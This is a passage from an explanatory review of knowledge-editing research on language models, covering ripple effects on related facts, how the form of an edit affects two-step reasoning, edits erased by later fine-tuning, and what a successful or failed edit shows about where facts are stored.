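AlphaEdit and SUIT changed the answer every time a question used another name for the subject, but they mostly failed to update facts that followed from the edited fact. Even the good results may overstate how well edits generalize, since *PropMEND* (2025) points out that models can answer some of these questions by copying the answer from the edit. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that change weights scored below 50% in the original RippleEdits tests, and methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better.

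Some newer methods also edit the related facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports relative gains of 6% to 16% over the best earlier method on questions with two to four steps. But the method receives the other changed facts in each chain as part of the edit, so the test doesn't show that one edit spreads by itself. The test also counts an answer as correct if it is merely more probable than the old one.

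*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) explains why models fail to use newly learned facts in two-step questions. Fine-tuning stores "Paris" as a word to output at the end of a sentence, but the second step requires Paris as an entity the model can look up more facts about. Writing the fact in the second form let the model combine it with other facts more often than it combined facts it already knew. So the form of an edit can matter as well as its location, and a test with only one-step questions would not show this.

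Edits don't always survive further training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, then fine-tuned them on unrelated commonsense questions. With several methods, fine-tuning removed a larger share of the edits when more edits had been made. Edits made with AlphaEdit were especially fragile. AlphaEdit writes in directions that existing knowledge barely uses. This protects that knowledge from the edit, but later training can overwrite those directions just as easily.

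### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit proves that changing certain weights, with the rest of the model unchanged, was enough to change its answers to the test prompts. It doesn't prove that those weights held the old fact, or that the old fact is gone. Hase and colleagues add that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show whether edits work better where localization is stronger, whether that location is necessary, or whether another would have been better.

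To show that particular weights store a fact, researchers need to compare editing them with making edits of the same size elsewhere in the model. They also need to check whether the old answer can be recovered by asking the question in other formats, using probes, or retraining the model on different facts. If deleting the weights removes the fact under all these tests and leaves similar facts intact, the evidence that they stored it is much stronger, although another part of the model may still hold a copy that the tests missed.

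A failed edit is just as hard to interpret. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* found that, after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning on unrelated data made some failed edits work, raising the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. Those edits may already have written part of the new association into the weights, but too weakly to change the answer.
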